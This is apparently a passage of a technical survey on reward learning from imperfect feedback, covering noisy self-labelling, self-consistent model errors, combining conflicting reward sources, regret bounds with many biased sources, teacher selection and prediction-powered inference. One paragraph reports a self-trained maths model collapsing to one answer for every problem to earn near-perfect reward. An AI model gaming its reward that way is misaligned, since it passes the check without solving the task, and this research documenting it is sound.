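Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same exchange rate by another route. Their limit on the gap grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so doubling the first factor takes four times as many labels to offset. Their result requires a learner that knows the error rate and corrects for it:

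corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

The *loss* is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Over many random errors, the corrected loss averages out to the penalty that clean labels would have given. CoAct makes no such correction and treats its own labels exactly like the oracle's. Uncorrected random errors mainly make preferences look weaker than they are. For example, a true reward gap of 2 produces an 88% preference, which 25% errors would reduce to 69%. A learner that didn't correct for the errors would infer a gap of 0.8, though it would still rank the two options correctly.

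### When the model is wrong every time

The theorem assumes *symmetric* noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that a quarter of the problems involve successive discounts, and that the model gets all of these wrong by adding the percentages but labels the rest correctly. Its overall error rate is 25%, so the theorem still gives a factor of 1.87.

On the discount problems, though, the learner gets about 75 clean labels for the right method and 750 model labels for the wrong one. Without the model labels, it would have had only the 75 clean ones, all for the right method. If the model's errors had been random, about 640 labels would have been for the right method and 190 for the wrong one. More model labels would not help, because the error is systematic.

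If *e* is 100%, (1 − 2e)² equals 1, the same as for a perfect source. This makes sense if the learner knows that the source is always wrong, since it can reverse every label. The theorem rules out such a source by requiring *e* to be below 50%, but an average of 25% meets that requirement and can still include a group of problems on which every label is wrong, which the formula doesn't show.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They asked models trivia and science questions and called an error *self-consistent* if 15 random samples all agreed with the model's main, incorrect answer. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors did not. A detector that looked for disagreement among samples was good at finding the other errors, but on self-consistent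 ones it did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) partly tested how such errors affect training. They replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, then rewarded the model for matching the altered data. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models learned nearly as well as with clean data. At 50%, the Llama models did noticeably worse, while Qwen models tolerated 70% on maths and science. This is encouraging, but they chose the problems to corrupt at random, so no type of problem had only wrong answers.

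Repeatedly training a model on its own majority answers can make it agree on mistakes more often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a maths model whenever its answer matched the majority of its 32 attempts. At first, it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. On the largest dataset, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, it was giving almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned a nearly perfect reward.

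Rising consistency is weak evidence that self-labelling is working. Xu and colleagues report that CoAct's models became more consistent with each round, and that the correlation between consistency and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.87 to 0.97. But training on majority answers makes a model more consistent whether or not those answers are right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that training a Qwen model on majority answers raised its consistency to the limit much faster than training on correct answers did, without a matching gain in accuracy.

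CoAct has some protection because it runs for only four rounds and the oracle corrects some mistakes in each. It also keeps whichever version of the model does best on a separate set of 800 or 1,000 problems with known answers, much as Shafayat and colleagues recommend. Those answers provide correct information beyond the 300 oracle labels a round. A learner of personal taste would have no equivalent unless Ruth answered more questions.

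The distance check is also limited because it uses the activations of the model whose mistakes it is meant to find. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on such activations and found that these were also worse at spotting self-consistent errors than ordinary ones. Adding a second model's activations improved detection. Different models seem to make self-consistent errors on different questions. Llama3.1-70B kept repeating a wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. CoAct could therefore send the oracle the pairs on which its model is consistent but another model disagrees.

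## Two sources that disagree about the same goal (Multitask Inverse Reward Design)

CoAct's oracle can settle a disagreement because maths problems have correct answers. Suppose instead that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to cake in weak moments. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof use this example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021) to ask what a program should believe when two confident estimates of one person's reward function conflict.

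### Why multiplying the evidence fails

The standard approach, which MAPLE also uses, multiplies the likelihoods. Suppose Alice has said five times that she would prefer toast, but has chosen cake five times. The program compares three hypotheses: a reward gap of 2 in favour of toast, a gap of 2 in favour of cake, or no gap. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to all ten observations.

| Hypothesis | Probability of her five statements | Probability of her five choices | Product | Posterior |
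|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers toast | 0.53 | 0.000024 | 0.000013 | 1.3% |
| No preference | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 97.4% |
| Prefers cake | 0.000024 | 0.53 | 0.000013 | 1.3% |

Her statements alone would give "no preference" a probability of about 6%, and so would her choices alone. Together they give it 97%, even though neither kind of evidence favoured it on its own. Rescaling the products to add up to one also hides how badly all three hypotheses fit. If all ten observations had favoured toast, the toast hypothesis would have had a product of 0.28, almost 300 times the largest product in the table.

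Removing the "no preference" hypothesis doesn't help. Five observations of each kind give even odds, but each further slice of cake multiplies the odds in favour of cake by 7.4. After three more slices, they would be about 400 to 1. Alice probably eats more often than she talks about food, so the result would depend on which kind of evidence is more plentiful, even if the other kind is more reliable.

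The program's model of at least one source must be wrong. One remedy is to estimate how reliable each source is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits a separate reliability to each type of feedback, and reports that this improves learning even when people have systematic biases. It also finds that overestimating people's reliability seriously harms learning. If the program learned that one of Alice's statements should count a quarter as much as one of her choices, the original ten observations would favour cake by 1,800 to 1. But to measure how reliable her statements are, someone has to know what she really wants, which is what the two sources disagree about.

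### What a wider distribution should include

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start with two finished reward functions, each a list of weights on the same features. It doesn't matter how the program obtained them. Their method spreads probability over many reward functions rather than choosing one of the two, so the program stays uncertain until it learns more.

The program still has to act in the meantime. As the paper points out, nobody wants a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. The robot has to do something useful, ask good questions and avoid closing off options that it may need later. The paper derives four requirements, or *desiderata*, from these aims:

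- **Mix-and-match weights.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every list that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one source implies that Alice would pay $9 to save an hour and the other implies 11 cents, the distribution should also include the values in between.
- **Shared behaviour.** If both reward functions lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it should use soap without asking.
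- **Balance.** The distribution should lead to each source's preferred behaviour about equally often, even if one source happens to use larger numbers.

Combining weights from two sources can conflict with behaviour the sources agree on. Suppose the first source gives cake a weight of 3, pasta 1 and toast 0, while the second gives toast 3, pasta 1 and cake 0. Neither would lead a robot to make pasta. But taking the weight for cake from the second source and the weight for toast from the first makes pasta the favourite. Someone who trusts the sources where they agree would exclude this combination, but someone who thinks each weight may be wrong separately would include it.

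### Four flights

Intermediate trade-offs matter most when the program can ask a question. Suppose an assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice. She has asked for the shortest flight, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. But she has usually booked cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table shows each flight's total reward under both sets of weights and two mixtures of them.

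| Flight | Her request (−1, −9) | Past bookings (−9, −1) | Even mixture (−5, −5) | 70% request, 30% bookings (−3.4, −6.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −62.8 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −39.8 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −33.6 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −37.2 |
| Best choice | $9, 1 hour | $1, 9 hours | $2, 5 hours | $6, 2 hours |

As the share given to her request rises from zero, the best flight changes at 12.5%, 59% and 81%, so each of the four flights is best under some mixture. If the assistant used only the average, it would book the $2 flight and never discover that the other three were plausible.

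A better question would ask Alice to choose between the two middle flights. The $6 flight costs $4 more and saves three hours, so her answer shows whether an hour is worth more than about $1.33 to her. If she answers accurately and her true weights are some mixture of the two sources, either answer rules out two of the four flights.

### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their method *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD). It extends inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, because the designer presumably checked that it produced good behaviour. MIRD generates each reward function in its distribution in three steps:

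1. The program draws a random share between 0 and 1. In the experiments, this draw favoured shares near either end.
2. It simulates a set of attempts at the task. The share is the probability that an attempt follows one source's reward function, and the remaining attempts follow the other's.
3. It finds one reward function that explains the whole set as the work of a single, slightly erratic person.

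The last step uses *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for weights under which a noisy planner would collect, on average, as much of each feature as the simulated attempts did. If seven of ten attempts make cake and three make toast, the fitted reward for cake is 0.85 higher than for toast, because the planner then chooses cake 70% of the time. The program repeats the three steps to build the distribution.

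Because the averages match, a planner that follows any of these reward functions will behave, on average, like some mixture of the two sources. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, the program will do at least as well on average as it would by following the worse source. For example, if one source's plan is really worth 10 to Alice and the other's is worth 4, every mixture is worth between 4 and 10. This guarantee is of little use if both plans are bad.

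The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the program ran its simulations. In the flight example, MIRD simulates only the $9 flight and the $1 flight, apart from rare mistakes by the noisy planner. When a set contains both, the program needs weights that rank both above the flights in the middle. With price and time as the only features, this requires both weights to be positive, which would mean that Alice prefers higher prices and longer flights. Among these four flights, she still gets one that a source would have picked. But if an airline added a 12-hour flight for $12, those weights would rank it first.

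Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore stress that a distribution meant for a new environment must include the true reward function. For greater robustness, they propose a variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), which simulates attempts from all the mix-and-match lists. In the flight example, this adds the weights (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), both of which favour the $2 flight.

The paper compares the two methods with five simpler ones that work directly on the weights. The first adds the two lists of weights, and the second puts a bell curve of fixed width around their average. The third uses weighted averages of the two lists, the fourth uses weighted averages of all the mix-and-match lists, and the fifth uses a mix-and-match list chosen at random.

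| Method | Keeps shared behaviour | Mix-and-match weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | If the sources' behaviour matches on every feature | No | No | No |
| Bell curve | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Averages of the two lists | If the sources' behaviour matches on every feature | No | No | Roughly |
| Averages of mix-and-match lists | If all the lists lead to the same behaviour | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
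| Random mix-and-match list | If all the lists lead to the same behaviour | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | On each feature separately | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | If all the lists lead to the same behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Averages of the two lists covered every trade-off between price and time in the flight example. But with more features, a single share sets all the trade-offs at once, so the averages miss most combinations of trade-offs.

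Averaging can also lose a feature that the best options under both sources share. Suppose one source rewards only low prices and the other only speed, and the cheapest train and the fastest train are both direct. The average may favour a fairly cheap, fairly fast train that involves a change, while MIRD would keep to direct trains. That is better if Ruth hates changing, but worse if the two best trains were direct by coincidence.

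### Tests in a toy kitchen

The experiments use a small simulated kitchen in which a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. For each action, the robot's planner calculates

score = value of the action − λ × average loss of options

The loss is how much an action reduces what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing. The planner averages it over the reward functions in the distribution and ignores any gains. A higher λ makes the robot more cautious.

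One test used the weights from the pasta example. MIRD-IF and the three simpler methods that cover mix-and-match weights left the flour alone, because the person might want pasta. MIRD and the averages of the two lists made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but not pasta. The sum made cake or toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count leaving the flour as correct when they assess mix-and-match weights, and making dough as correct when they assess shared behaviour. So the test can't show which method is better without an assumption about how the sources go wrong.

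In another test, both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1. The program had inferred the smaller weight from a cake already in the kitchen. The robot baked another cake under every method except the bell curve. That method's distribution for the weight of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that cake is unwelcome. The robot therefore did not bake, in case it later had to avoid cakes, although there was no sign of this in either source.

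In the last test, one source gave toast a weight of 1 and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. The robot should make dough and then stop, since either dish might be right. With the sum of the two lists, it always made toast. Averages of the lists also lean towards toast. If the cake weight is 0.1, cake wins only when its source counts for more than 91% of the average. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast just because its weight was larger, since a robot that values only cake will bake cake whether the weight is 0.1 or 1.

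With both methods, however, the robot sometimes did nothing. If all the simulated attempts made toast, the fitting step could give cake and dough negative weights, and the robot then avoided making dough. MIRD-IF was also less balanced than MIRD in practice. Of the four ways to mix these cake and toast weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds, and no people or language models took part. They didn't test whether the wider distributions lead to better questions, which is the main reason for including intermediate trade-offs. They also warn that MIRD could require too much computation in realistic environments, since it runs inverse reinforcement learning separately for every reward function in the distribution.

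### Errors that both sources share

A wide distribution takes more questions to narrow down. If two sources disagree about ten weights, taking each weight from one source or the other gives 1,024 possible lists, and Ruth's ten answers would at best be just enough to tell them apart.

MIRD needs fewer questions because it accepts what the sources agree on, but this causes problems when both are wrong. Suppose Alice's words and her habits both lead a robot to use a soap that irritates her skin. The robot has no reason to ask about it. MIRD also gives no probability to reward functions that would lead to another soap, so her later answers couldn't correct the mistake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest a softer requirement that would leave some probability on every reward function.

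MIRD could combine the reward function that a language model derives from Ruth's instructions with the one that a program learns from her choices, though this is an inference, not a finding of the paper. Where the two conflicted, the program would stay uncertain and ask her, whereas MAPLE would multiply them.

Agreement would be weaker evidence if the language model had also read her booking history, or if both sources used a list of features that left out departure time. Using two language models as the sources could weaken the evidence further, given the shared errors that Zou and Liu found.

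### When a second source narrows the possibilities

A second source is more useful when it fills a gap left by the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes each source by the reward functions that even unlimited data from it couldn't distinguish. Suppose there are four candidate reward functions for Ruth, depending on whether she cares about price and whether she minds changing trains. Her choices among direct trains show only whether she cares about price, and her choices among trains at the same price show only whether she minds changing. Each source alone leaves two candidates, and combining them leaves one.

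Skalse and colleagues call this *complementary ambiguity*. They prove that if each source can distinguish at least one pair of reward functions that the other can't, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. This is because two reward functions remain indistinguishable under the combined data only if neither source can distinguish them.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design gives a less obvious example of two sources that complement each other. One reports the total reward of each journey, and the other reports the expected future reward of each action. The totals don't show which stage of the journey the reward came from. The expected values do, but they don't show how much of the expected reward for boarding a train comes from arriving on time and how much from arriving late.

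However, most of the sources they studied are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so observing someone in several environments may reveal more than collecting another kind of feedback in the same one.

The theorem assumes that the learner has a correct model of how people produce the data. Suppose Ruth's employer paid for the direct trains, so her choices wrongly suggest that price doesn't matter to her. The two sources still leave exactly one candidate, but it is the wrong one, and the program can't detect the error from the data. With Alice, the program could at least detect a conflict. Skalse and colleagues left the effects of wrong models to later work.

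Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied that question for programs that learn from behaviour. They found that the standard models of behaviour are robust to some errors but very sensitive to others. A small mistake about how heavily a person discounts later rewards, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function.

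*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But under some further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model's error. In the paper's experiments, more accurate models of people consistently led to better inferred rewards, so improving the model is often worthwhile.

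A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. If Ruth took the 5 a.m. train because the 9 a.m. train had sold out, a program that treats both as available will infer that she likes early starts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies these mistakes. In the paper's most extreme case, the person's feedback pushes the program strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Using MIRD to combine that result with a second source would limit the damage, but only if the second source disagreed with it.

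### Using words and movements to clarify each other

Later work has combined a language model with human demonstrations, but for sources that are ambiguous rather than contradictory. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who guides a robot arm around a laptop and says only "Stay away". The words don't identify the object, and the curved path might have been meant to avoid the laptop or to stay close to the person. Together, the words and the path suggest that the laptop is what matters.

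The system gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 suggests fuller instructions that would explain the difference between the paths. GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system slightly changes the unmarked numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes.

In a simulated test with six preferences, GPT-5's suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. With the clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers GPT-4o marked were relevant, up from 53%, and it marked 88% of the relevant numbers, down from 91%.

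A missed number does more harm if the program deletes every unmarked number. Hwang and colleagues tried deleting them, and it performed poorly with GPT-4o's marks. The penalty worked better because the reward model could still use an unmarked number if the demonstrations supported doing so strongly enough. Across simulation and a real robot, their method outperformed earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data.

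In the simulations, the instructions and the reward used for scoring came from the same true preferences, so the instructions could be incomplete but never false. On the real robot, two experts demonstrated preferences that the researchers had given them. Neither test included someone like Alice, who might say "Stay away from the laptop" while guiding the arm straight past it.

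## Pooling many imperfect sources or choosing which one to ask

When two sources conflict, Multitask Inverse Reward Design leaves the conflict unresolved until the person says more. A company with several language models and a few paid annotators could instead ask all of them every question and pool the answers, or choose which one to ask each question. Theorists have studied both approaches, assuming that one correct reward function exists and every source reports it imperfectly.

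### Regret and the error budget

Suppose a rail company is replacing its journey planner. For each request, the old and new planners each propose a journey, and several language models pick the better one. The new planner learns from their choices as it goes. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of arrangement in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. They call each round an *episode*. There are K episodes and M sources, and every source judges every pair.

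An ideal judge, who knows the correct reward function, would prefer the new planner's journey with some probability, given by a curve such as Bradley–Terry's. *Regret* adds up how far the new planner falls short by this measure:

regret = sum over K episodes of (best possible planner's chance of beating the old one − current planner's chance)

If the best possible planner would win 70% of the time and the current one wins 65%, the episode adds 0.05 to the regret. A regret of 110 over 10,000 episodes is an average shortfall of 1.1 percentage points in win rate.

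Shi and colleagues measure a source's error as the difference between its probability of making a choice and the ideal judge's. If the ideal judge would choose the new planner's journey 80% of the time and a language model would choose it 78% of the time, the model's error is 0.02. They assume that each source's errors over all K episodes add up to at most a budget ω. The errors may be spread evenly or concentrated in a few bad mistakes, and they may depend on what happened earlier.

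### How far extra sources help

The paper's main result is an algorithm whose regret is at most of the order of

√(K/M) + ω

This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for the number of features. The square root comes from random noise in the answers, which extra sources reduce, but they do not reduce ω. The table gives the bound for 10,000 episodes.

| Sources | ω = 10 | ω = 200 |
|---|---|---|
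| 1 | 110 | 300 |
| 4 | 60 | 250 |
| 100 | 20 | 210 |

Going from one source to four nearly halves the bound when ω is 10, but lowers it by only a sixth when ω is 200. Over 10,000 episodes, a budget of 200 allows an average error of only two percentage points.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger, and the larger term is always at least half their sum.

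To see where the noise term comes from, suppose one route beats the old planner's choice 51% of the time and the alternatives do so 50% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 10,000 answers. With one answer per episode, the planner may choose wrongly for most of 10,000 episodes and lose 0.01 each time, for a total loss of about 100. With four answers per episode, the hardest difference to detect is half as large, and so is the loss.

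The term for ω arises because sources can hide which option is better. Suppose one of two routes wins 52% of the time and the other 50%, but every source answers by tossing a coin. The sources are off by 0.02 only when the planner picks the better route, so they stay within an error budget of 200. Their answers contain no information, so the planner picks the worse route half the time on average. It loses 0.02 in each of about 5,000 episodes, for a total regret of 100. Adding a thousand more such sources wouldn't reduce that regret.

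The abstract gives a simple form of the upper bound, but the theorems support it only if the planner already knows what its choices lead to. If the planner also has to learn which trains run late, the bound gains another term that grows with √K and doesn't shrink with M, because four opinions about one journey still provide only one observation of whether the train was late.

### Treating every label as unbiased

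Shi and colleagues show that the obvious way to pool answers can produce a loss of the order of ω√K, capped at K. This method fits one reward function to all the answers and assumes that the errors are random. With K = 10,000 episodes and ω = 10, the loss is 1,000 instead of 110. With ω = 200, the formula gives 20,000, so the cap applies and the planner could do as badly as possible in every episode.

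The learner in this counterexample is *optimistic*, meaning that it calculates a range of plausible scores for each plan and tries the plan whose range reaches highest. This makes it explore options it has little data on. But the ranges allow only for random noise, so a bias can push the true reward function outside them, and the learner may then keep choosing a poor plan for many episodes. The proof of the harmful case relies on earlier work on *bandits*, a simpler class of repeated-choice problems. The paper has no experiments, so it is hard to say how often ordinary pooling would fail this badly.

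The remedy is to give less weight to labels on unfamiliar comparisons, where an error does the most damage. Suppose the planner has seen four comparisons involving a night train. An error of 0.2 in one of them shifts their average by 0.05. After 400 such comparisons, the same error would shift it by 0.0005. The algorithm therefore calculates how much the reward functions that are still plausible disagree about a comparison, relative to how much they disagreed about earlier ones. If this ratio is Υ, then

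weight = 1 / √max(1, Υ)

A familiar comparison, with a ratio of 1 or less, gets full weight. A ratio of 4 halves the weight, and a ratio of 16 cuts it to a quarter. As night trains become familiar, new labels about them get full weight and outweigh the early ones. The algorithm also widens its ranges to allow for ω. Together, these changes keep the effect of bias on the order of ω instead of ω√K.

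Widening the ranges correctly requires someone to supply ω or an upper limit on it. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which is 100 for one source over 10,000 episodes and 50 for four sources. If the true ω is larger than the supplied value, the guarantee no longer holds.

All the labels in an episode get the same weight, so the weights don't pick out unreliable sources. The budget is also the same for every source. Suppose a person's errors add up to 10 and those of three language models add up to 200 each. The common budget then has to be 200, and the bound is 250 for all four sources, compared with 110 for the person alone. Even with the average of the four budgets, the bound would be about 200. Adding the models weakens the guarantee because the algorithm can't treat the person as more trustworthy.

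### A bias that grows with the data

The bound is most useful if ω stays small while K grows, which means that errors become rarer or smaller. A language model that always leans the same way doesn't behave like that. If it is off by an average of *b* on every question, ω equals *b* × K, and the average shortfall per episode is of the order of

1/√(KM) + b

The table shows this bound, in percentage points, for a model that is off by two points.

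| Episodes | One source | Four sources with the same bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.00 | 7.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

Adding episodes or copies of the model cannot bring the bound below two points. The bias makes up most of the bound after 2,500 episodes with one source, or after 625 with four.

Models biased in different directions would cancel some of each other's bias. The bound does not include this effect because it covers the worst case. How much bias would cancel in practice probably depends on the task, since the models Zou and Liu tested shared errors, while those Tan and colleagues tested mostly did not.

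In another respect, the bound is too pessimistic, because ω also counts harmless differences. Suppose the ideal judge would choose the better journey 88% of the time, and a language model chooses it every time. Their choice probabilities differ by 0.12 on each question, which adds up to 1,200 over 10,000 episodes, even though the model never picks the worse journey. Random errors also count toward ω, although extra labels can make up for them, as the exchange rate in CoAct's theorem shows. A large ω therefore removes the guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the source is harmful.

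### Choosing the question and the teacher together

Asking every source every question uses up labels quickly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) studies a learner with a fixed number of labels, which chooses both the question and the one source, called a *teacher*, that will answer it. (This Liu did not write *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and this Shi did not write the regret bounds.) The reward is a weighted sum of features, and each teacher has a consistency β for each topic, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. A teacher with a β of 0 answers at random, a β of 1 leaves the formula unchanged, and higher values mean fewer mistakes. A lawyer might have a β of 3 on contracts and 0.5 on jazz.

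To choose, the learner uses *D-optimal design*, a method from the statistics of experiments. Suppose it has to learn two weights, for price and for changes of train, from four answers. Each question isolates one feature, with a difference of one unit. An answer adds

p(1 − p) × β²

of information about that feature's weight, where *p* is the predicted chance that the teacher picks A. Before the learner knows anything, *p* is one half, so an answer from a teacher with a β of 1 adds 0.25.

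| Four questions | Information about price | Information about changes | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about price | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Three about price, one about changes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Two about each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

D-optimal design maximises the *determinant* of the table of information, which in this simple case is the product of the amounts of information about the two weights. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The region is about 15% larger after the three-to-one split than after the even one, and four questions about price provide no information about the weight for changes. The method can also choose questions one at a time. After the three-to-one split, another question about price would raise the determinant by a third, while another about changes would double it.

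When questions mix several features, the determinant also accounts for overlap in what they reveal. The learner calculates the increase for every pairing of an available question with a teacher, picks the best pairing, asks that teacher the question, updates its weights and repeats the process.

### Why a less consistent teacher can be more useful

A more expert source doesn't always provide more information. The next table shows the same formula applied to one question where the learner predicts a near-tie and another where it predicts a clear winner.

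| Teacher | Near-tie (reward gap 0.5) | Clear winner (reward gap 2) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| β = 3 | 1.34 | 0.02 |

On the near-tie, the expert's answer gives the learner more information than five of the ordinary teacher's. When there is a clear winner, the expert picks it 99.8% of the time and would pick it about as often if the gap were larger, so her answer reveals little about the size of the gap. The ordinary teacher picks it 88% of the time, and that rate changes noticeably with the gap. The learner needs the size of the gap to estimate the weights.

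Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent teacher is not always the most informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had earlier found the same in experiments where the learner chose which teacher to ask but drew its questions at random.

Liu and colleagues infer that questions about law should not go only to lawyers, but this claims more than their theorem supports. In their model, all teachers share one reward function and differ only in how often they make mistakes, so a musician can contribute useful mistakes but not a different view of the law. The mistakes are useful only if they become rarer as the difference in reward between the answers grows. If a teacher picks the wrong answer one time in ten, however obvious the choice, those mistakes reveal nothing about the size of that difference.

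### The guarantee and the tests

As labels accumulate, the joint rule approaches the largest determinant possible, which is at least as large as the one from choosing only questions or only teachers. The program then picks responses by maximising the lowest reward that is still plausible. After T labels, its expected reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order 1/√T, so four times as many labels halve the bound. The regret bound implies the same rate when ω is zero, because the average shortfall is then 1/√(KM), and K × M is the total number of labels.

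This guarantee assumes that the learner knows every β and that teachers make only random errors, so it doesn't account for bias. A language model that favours long answers would bias the weights towards length, and giving it a low β would reduce that bias but not remove it.

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 simulated teachers, five topics and 10,000 candidate questions. They then used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, with annotators sorted into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics. The simulation column shows how far the learned weights were from the true ones after 1,000 labels, so lower is better. For PRISM, the program learned from up to 5,000 labels, then picked one of two to four responses to each question. The last column gives the average human rating of its picks.

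| What the program chose | Simulation: distance from true weights | PRISM: average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Question and teacher | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Question only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Teacher only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

Choosing both the question and the source did best in each test. In the simulation, most of the gain came from choosing questions, but on PRISM, choosing only the questions was slightly worse than picking at random, possibly because the program chose 50 combinations at a time without checking whether they overlapped. The gains on PRISM were also small, about one point over random choice, or half a point when the program chose 100 combinations at a time.

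The distances in the simulation are large. The five true weights were all one half or minus one half, so setting every weight to zero would have come at least as close to them as the best method did. The learned weights can still rank options better than zeros can, because they may point in roughly the right direction, but the simulation is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well any of them learned.

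The PRISM test also differs considerably from hiring real teachers. Each stored comparison records one annotator's preference, and the paper doesn't explain how the program got an answer when it chose a group other than that annotator's. Liu and colleagues also had to estimate β for 308 combinations of group and topic, which in practice would require earlier answers from every group. Errors in these estimates may not matter much. In another simulation, the results stayed stable when they added random amounts of up to 3 to the values of β used for choosing, but they tried only overestimates.

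They also tested three language models as teachers, on questions sorted into five topics. Choosing both the question and the teacher again gave the most accurate reward model. But they required each model's five β values to add up to 10, so all three had the same average consistency. The test therefore couldn't include an expert who is better on every topic than a cheap language model.

### What prices change

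In Liu and colleagues' method, the budget is a number of labels, so an expert's answer uses as much of it as a small language model's. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives each teacher a price. Its learner estimates each teacher's β and weighs the information in an answer against that price. A simpler rule divides the value of an answer by its price, which can reduce total cost, according to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022). The survey traces the idea of choosing the question and the source together to *proactive learning*, a 2008 method designed for annotators who may make mistakes or refuse to answer.

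Suppose the expert has a β of 3 and a language model has a β of 1. On the near-tie, the expert's answer contains 5.7 times as much information as the model's, so she provides more information per dollar only if she charges less than 5.7 times as much. If she charges 50 cents and the model costs one cent, the model provides nearly nine times as much information per dollar. On the question with a clear winner, the model would be the better choice even at equal prices.

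This calculation treats the model's errors as random. If the model is also biased, the expression 1/√(labels) + *b* roughly shows when the expert becomes worth her price. The next table keeps the prices at 50 cents and one cent and ignores constants. It assumes that the expert is unbiased and that she and the model are otherwise equally noisy.

| Budget | Labels from the expert | Labels from the model | The expert is the better buy if the model's bias exceeds |
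|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 | 10,000 | 6.1 points |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 points |
| $10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 points |

With $100, the cheap model is the better choice unless its bias is large. With $10,000, noise is no longer much of a problem for either source, so the expert is the better choice even if the model is only slightly biased. To use the table, the company needs to estimate the model's bias, which requires trusted answers to some of the same questions.

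## Using a few human labels to correct a language model's bias (prediction-powered inference)

If the rail company has human answers to some of the same questions, it can measure the language model's bias and subtract it. Suppose it wants to know how often passengers would prefer the new planner's journey (A) to the old planner's (B). A language model labels 10,000 pairs and picks A in 62% of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that such a figure estimates how often the model prefers A, which may differ from how often people do. More model labels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct any such difference.

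Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct figures like this one without assuming anything about how the model makes its mistakes. The company draws another 400 pairs at random from the same source, and both the passengers and the model label them. Suppose they disagree on 60 pairs, or 15%. On 40 of these the model picked A and the passengers picked B, and on the other 20 it was the reverse. The model's count for A is therefore 20 pairs too high, or five points, and the company subtracts five points from the 62%:

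corrected share = model's share for A on the large set − (model's share − people's share, on the human-labelled sample)

The result is 57%, with a margin of error of 3.9 points either way at 95% confidence. The 400 human labels alone would have given a margin of 4.9 points, and the company would have needed about 625 of them to match the corrected estimate. The gain comes from the variance, which has two parts:

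variance = variance of the model's labels / 10,000 + variance of the model's errors / 400

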